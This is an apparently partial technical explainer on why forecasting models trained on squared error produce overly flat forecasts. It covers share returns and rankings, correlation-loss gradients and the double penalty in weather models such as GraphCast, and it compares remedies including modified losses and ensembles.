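| Taylor diagram: distance to the outcomes' point | 1.41, from the origin | 0.89 | 2.28 | 5 | Bias |
| Forecast information, rα | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 | Whether low spread comes from caution or ignorance |
| Miscalibration / uncertainty | 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0 | Whether calibrated forecasts separate the cases |
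| Discrimination / uncertainty | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | How far apart the forecasts are |

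## What happens when forecasting models are trained on squared error?

Developers train a machine-learned forecaster by adjusting its parameters to lower a score on past data, called the loss. If the loss is squared error, the spread of the forecasts should approach r s_x, the value that minimizes the error for their correlation, and the forecasts should become nearly constant when the outcomes are hard to predict. Researchers have found this reduced spread in share price and weather forecasts, and have tried to counteract it by changing the loss.

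### Flat forecasts of share returns

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* uses hourly data on 1,000 US shares from 2015 to early 2026. The models took the last 96 hourly values for one share as input and predicted the next one, either the return (the change in the logarithm of the price) or the change in the logarithm of trading volume. They were trained on data up to late 2022 and tested on later data.

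They trained the same small neural network in three ways: to minimise squared error, to maximise correlation, and to minimise a combined loss that they call Calibrank:

loss = MSE − λ × average correlation, with λ = 1.

Each pair here comes from one of the 1,000 shares in a single hour, so spread means variation across shares. The spread ratios and correlations are averages over 1,455 trading hours.

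| Target | Training objective | Spread ratio | Correlation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.00043 |
| Returns | Correlation only | 25.3 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| Returns | Combined | 1.84 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |
| Volume | Squared error | 0.391 | 0.530 | 3.19 |
| Volume | Correlation only | 0.233 | 0.550 | 7.08 |
| Volume | Combined | 0.391 | 0.538 | 3.18 |

When the network was trained on squared error, its return forecasts varied less than 3% as much as the actual returns. The same network's forecasts of volume changes for the same shares varied 39% as much as the actual changes.

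Volume is much easier to predict, and predictability limits the best spread. Take the ideal forecast from earlier, the average outcome given the available information. The spread of the ideal forecasts sets a ceiling:

ceiling = spread of the ideal forecasts / s_x.

For any forecasts based on the same information,

r = (correlation of the forecasts with the ideal ones) × ceiling.

The correlation in brackets is at most 1, so neither r nor the best spread ratio, which equals r, can exceed the ceiling. If the predictable part of returns has a hundredth of the variance of the unpredictable part, the ceiling is √(0.01/1.01), or about 0.10. Even perfect use of the information then gives forecasts with about a tenth of the standard deviation of returns. Forecasts this weak can still be worth having. If forecasts and returns follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.05 means getting the direction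 right 51.6% of the time.

The network's return forecasts varied even less than their correlation with actual returns justified. Going by the averages, multiplying the forecasts by about 1.7 would have minimised the squared error. But this would only have raised the skill within each hour from about 0.0018 to 0.0021, so squared error barely penalised the network for getting the spread wrong.

The researchers also ran two large pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, on 97 public benchmark configurations. To estimate how predictable each configuration was, they measured the share of variance, R², that a set of simpler models could explain. The ratio of the forecasts' spread to the outcomes' spread had a correlation with √R² of 0.87 for TimesFM and 0.88 for Chronos. Where R² was at least 0.30, both models' forecasts had about three quarters of the outcomes' spread. In the six configurations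 where R² was below 0.05, they had less than 6%. These correlations are strong, but they don't test the ceiling itself, because the simpler models may have missed something predictable.

Training on absolute error leads to the same flat forecasts as training on squared error when the possible outcomes are symmetric around their mean, because the mean and the median are then the same. Of 15 pretrained models with a published forecasting loss, only four use squared error or something close to it.

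Andreoletti (2026) had independently reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*. When price changes are mostly unpredictable, squared error should produce flat forecasts even if the model is well designed and well trained.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested whether five pretrained models had any skill at forecasting returns on two US share-index futures, 5 to 120 minutes ahead, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The benchmark was a constant forecast of zero return. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat it on absolute error. In a separate check on development data, Upadhyay rescaled each set of forecasts by the factor that worked best in hindsight. Shrinking the forecasts this way reduced their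 error but revealed no useful skill. The best results came within about half a percent of the benchmark's error, and none beat it by the margin set in advance.

The same study contains an example of a misleading correlation. When Upadhyay converted the forecasts from returns to price levels, every model's correlation with the actual price was above 0.9996. The no-change forecast, which repeats the last price, had an even higher correlation.

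### Ranking the shares is a separate problem

An investor choosing among shares needs to know which will do better than others in the same hour. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* shows that errors measured one share at a time don't determine how well forecasts rank the shares against each other, even when the forecasts have plenty of spread.

Suppose there are two shares. Each one's forecasts and returns have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 over time. The bias and spread terms are zero, so for each share

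MSE = 2 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.40.

Let g be the correlation between the forecast for one share and the return of the other. The MSE doesn't contain g, because it only compares each forecast with its own share's return. But g affects the ranking of the two shares. If g is positive, a high forecast for the first share tends to come with a high return for the second as well, which makes the forecast less useful for choosing between them.

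To find out by how much, we can compare the difference between the two forecasts with the difference between the two returns. If the two forecasts are uncorrelated with each other, and so are the two returns, the correlation between these differences is 0.3 − g. With only two shares, the correlation across shares in any one hour is 1 if the forecasts rank them correctly and −1 if they don't. For normally distributed values, the average of this correlation is (2/π) × arcsin(0.3 − g).

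| g | MSE for each share | Expected correlation across shares | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.40 | 0.371 | 69% |
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.194 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.032 | 52% |

The forecasts have full spread in every row, so this is unrelated to the correlation term vanishing when a forecast is constant. Rescaling wouldn't help, because multiplying both forecasts by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

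The researchers point out that the ideal squared-error forecast can still rank the shares as well as the available information allows. Problems arise when training has to choose among many imperfect models with almost the same squared error. When forecasting volume, the network trained on squared error already had a correlation of 0.530 across shares, and training on correlation alone raised it only to 0.550.

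On returns, the network trained on correlation ranked outcomes much better than the one trained on squared error, using the same inputs. After rescaling, its forecasts would also have had a lower squared error, with a skill of about 0.015 within each hour instead of 0.002, by the formula for potential skill. Training on squared error had therefore missed a solution with lower squared error.

When the comparison was repeated with twelve network designs, the combined loss improved the correlation in all twelve, raising the average from 0.062 to 0.123. The average MSE also rose, from 0.00043 to 0.00058. Training on correlation alone gave an average MSE of 0.49, more than 800 times that of the combined loss. Correlation also depended on the network design, ranging from −0.011 to 0.118 with squared error.

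Training on correlation alone doesn't constrain the scale of the forecasts, which is why their spread was able to grow to 25 times that of the returns. The combined loss is supposed to limit the spread, and the researchers treat a spread ratio near 1 as the goal. But at a correlation of 0.126, squared error is lowest when the spread ratio is also 0.126. Rescaling the forecasts doesn't change the correlation part of the loss, so the combined loss is lowest at that same ratio. The observed ratio of 1.84 therefore suggests that training stopped well short of the minimum. Multiplying those forecasts by about 0.07 would remove most of the excess error without changing their ranking.

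A smaller λ also helped. In a version of the loss that weighted some hours more heavily, λ = 0.1 produced almost the same correlation as λ = 1 with about half the squared error. The researchers ran this comparison on the test data after the fact, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish the best setting. All the evidence on ranking comes from one set of shares, and the researchers make no claim about the market as a whole.

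### Why correlation can stop improving during training

Yan and colleagues studied a different difficulty, in models that already have correlation in their loss:

loss = MSE + λ(1 − r).

Yan and colleagues' models predict one number from many similar inputs, such as the frames of a video. They use attention, which gives each input a weight and takes a weighted average. During training, the correlation often levels off early while the MSE keeps falling. Yan and colleagues found this pattern in all eight public data sets they checked.

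This can happen because a model can lower its MSE by correcting the mean and spread of its forecasts, which doesn't change r. But the three-term split also contains r, so we still need to explain why the correlation term has so little effect.

Training relies on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each forecast changes the loss. For the correlation, the gradient is

change in r per unit change in f = [1 / (n s_f)] × (x′/s_x − r f′/s_f).

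Because of the factor 1/s_f, the same change in a forecast changes r less when the forecasts are more spread out. For example, lowering B's forecast for the driest of the five towns by 0.01 centimetres raises B's correlation by about 0.001. If B's forecasts had a tenth of the spread, the same change would raise it by about 0.012, because 0.01 centimetres would be larger relative to the differences between towns.

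A model's forecasts usually vary little at the start of training and more later. As they spread out, the gradient of r weakens relative to that of the MSE. For B, the typical size of the r gradient falls from 1.63 times that of the MSE gradient at a tenth of full spread to 0.24 times at full spread, so the MSE increasingly determines how training changes the model.

This is consistent with the earlier result that MSE responds less to the correlation r when the forecast spread s_f is small. The response of MSE to r is proportional to s_f, while the response of r to the forecasts is proportional to 1/s_f. The two factors cancel in the gradient of MSE, so the part that improves correlation doesn't weaken as the spread grows, whereas the gradient of the added correlation loss does.

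The remedy is to multiply the added loss by the current spread:

added loss = λ s_f (1 − r).

The training program treats s_f as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower the new part of the loss by shrinking its forecasts to a constant. With s_f fixed, the new part pushes the forecasts in the same direction as the correlation term of the MSE, so adding it amounts to giving that term extra weight.

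Yan and colleagues also changed the attention. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages, so if all of a video's frames are alike, no choice of weights moves the result far from the plain average. Their version can go beyond that range and sharpens the weights when the frames are similar. The table shows results for three of the public data sets.

| Data set | r, standard model | r, attention changes only | r, all changes | MSE, standard model | MSE, all changes |
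|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.598 | 6,108 | 5,790 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.408 | 0.418 | 0.420 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Superconductivity | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.930 | 177 | 158 |

Both correlation and MSE improved, so the standard models had not learned everything they could from the data. The rescaled loss accounts for most of the gain in correlation on the superconductivity data set but only a small part of it on the online news data set, so the weakening gradient is at most part of the explanation. The gains are modest, and the published results for these data sets have no margins of error.

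On videos of people giving opinions, adding the ordinary correlation loss to a leading model raised its correlation from 0.783 to 0.791 but slightly increased its absolute error. The full set of changes raised the correlation to 0.806 and reduced the absolute error from 0.721 to 0.695. For predictions of gene activity from images of breast tumours, the average correlation rose from 0.629 to 0.716. It improved in each of three splits of the data, though results differed a lot between them.

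### The double penalty for a misplaced storm

Suppose a storm raises the wind by 10 metres per second in one of five towns and leaves the others calm. A forecaster predicts the storm at the right strength but in the wrong town. The forecast is 10 too low in one town and 10 too high in another, so the MSE is 200/5 = 40. Meteorologists call these two errors from one misplaced storm the double penalty. Forecasting no storm gives an error in only one town and an MSE of 20.

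Suppose a forecaster knows that a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. Choosing one town gives an MSE of either 0 or 40, for an average of 20. Forecasting an increase of 5 in both towns gives an MSE of 10 whichever one the storm hits. The best forecast for squared error is therefore a weak storm spread over both towns, which won't occur.

Misplacing a weather system raises squared error most when the system is small, because the same shift is a larger part of its size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for the error from forecasting a wave-shaped pattern in the wrong place. By that formula, a 50-kilometre shift produces over 1,000 times as much squared error for a pattern that repeats every 200 kilometres as for one of equal strength that repeats every 8,000. Once the shift exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, the correlation is below 0.5,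 and leaving the pattern out gives a lower error than forecasting it at full strength.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, used this dependence on size to change the loss. They separated each weather map into patterns of different sizes, in the way one can separate a sound into frequencies. At each size, the forecast and the true map have amplitudes a_f and a_x, which measure how strongly the pattern varies. Coherence, c, measures how well the two patterns match in position. The MSE is then the sum over all sizes of

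(a_f − a_x)² + 2 a_f a_x (1 − c).

These are the spread and correlation terms, calculated separately for each size of pattern. The global average counts as the largest pattern, so there is no separate bias term. For a given coherence, squared error is lowest when a_f = c a_x. Small patterns are the hardest to predict, so their coherence is lowest and a model trained on squared error blurs them most.

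Subich and colleagues saw this while training a version of GraphCast. For patterns about 400 kilometres across, the amplitude ratio fell quickly to the level of the coherence, and then both rose slowly together. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports amplitude ratios close to the coherence for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a new model called PARADIS. It reports a ratio of about 1 for patterns of every size in the European physics-based model.

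The new loss replaces a_f a_x in the second part with the square of whichever amplitude is larger:

(a_f − a_x)² + 2 max(a_f, a_x)² (1 − c).

When a_f is below a_x, blurring the forecast no longer shrinks the second part. The table compares the two losses for a pattern with a true amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.4.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 2.01 |
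| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 1.65 | 2.12 |

The new loss is lowest when the forecast has the true amplitude, whatever the coherence. It also penalizes a nearly flat forecast for poor correlation, which squared error largely fails to do. The coherence of an exactly flat forecast is still undefined, so the new loss needs a convention for that case.

Subich and colleagues trained the published GraphCast model further with this loss. The extra training took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of this kind from scratch. They then tested the retrained model on the weather of 2022.

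In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the true variance in patterns of about 1,250 kilometres, and more in smaller ones. The retrained model kept nearly all of the variance but had too much in patterns smaller than about 160 kilometres. The paper describes this as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the first is the scale at which blurring becomes serious and the second is the scale at which noise begins.

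The original model made hurricanes too weak, and more so the further ahead it forecast. The model retrained with the new loss made them about as strong as they are in the European centre's analyses, which are themselves slightly too weak. Both models forecast the storms' positions equally well.

To measure accuracy, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. They scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to a set of forecasts. Lower is better. They also trained GraphCast further on squared and on absolute error, to separate the effect of the new loss from that of extra training. These are the scores about five days ahead:

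| Version of GraphCast | Pressure pattern | Temperature | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training on squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| More training on the new loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Extra training on absolute error did better than the new loss on humidity and wind, and almost as well on the other two. Across all 12 published comparisons at three forecast ranges, absolute error came first in eight and the new loss in four. Better scores are therefore a weak argument for the new loss. A stronger one is that only the model trained on the new loss kept realistic detail in small patterns. The new loss made short-range rainfall forecasts worse, which Subich and colleagues attribute to rain being patchy and never negative, so that it doesn't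 separate naturally into waves.

Other groups have since used the loss. *FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to a British model with a coarser grid. Root mean squared error rose by only a few percent, small patterns kept much more of their strength, and the peak winds of Hurricane Ian were more realistic, though the pressure at the storm's centre still didn't fall far enough. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) used the loss in a short final phase of training to get sharper forecasts. Training the model from the same starting point to predict several steps ahead instead lowers the error at long range but smooths the maps.

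The new loss can also serve as a score to check whether a model ranks well only because its forecasts are smooth. In *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate climate simulations of distant planets, replacing root mean squared error with the new score hardly changed the ranking.

### What each remedy gives up

The remedies differ in squared error even when they use the same information. The table applies the earlier formulas to a case where the ideal forecast has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes. An ensemble here is a set of forecasts drawn at random from the outcomes possible given that information.

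| Forecast | Spread ratio | Correlation | MSE / s_x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for squared error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| The same forecast stretched to full spread | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| One member of an ideal ensemble | 1 | 0.16 | 1.68 |
| Average of many members | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 |

Adding correlation to the loss can leave the forecasts at the wrong scale, unless the squared-error part is strong enough and training lasts long enough to correct it. This doesn't affect rankings, but anyone who needs more than a ranking would have to recalibrate the forecasts afterwards.

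Subich and colleagues propose a loss that produces maps with realistic variation but not the lowest squared error. This suits someone who needs to judge how severe a storm could become, but not someone who wants the most accurate forecast for a particular town. The new loss also doesn't help users tell which details to trust, because it rewards full amplitude even in patterns the model can barely predict.

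An ensemble avoids this choice because its members can vary realistically while their average has the lowest squared error. However, it requires many runs instead of one, and any single member is a poor forecast by itself. The members also may not be sharp. Subich and colleagues cite a well-calibrated ensemble built from 29 separately trained models that each produced overly smooth maps.

Predicting a full probability distribution for each outcome keeps the uncertainty that a flat point forecast leaves out, but it doesn't solve the ranking problem. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* surveys 18 published training objectives, several of which fit full distributions, and all of them score each series separately. A model could therefore give the right range of returns for every one of 1,000 shares and still be poor at predicting which will do best in the next hour.
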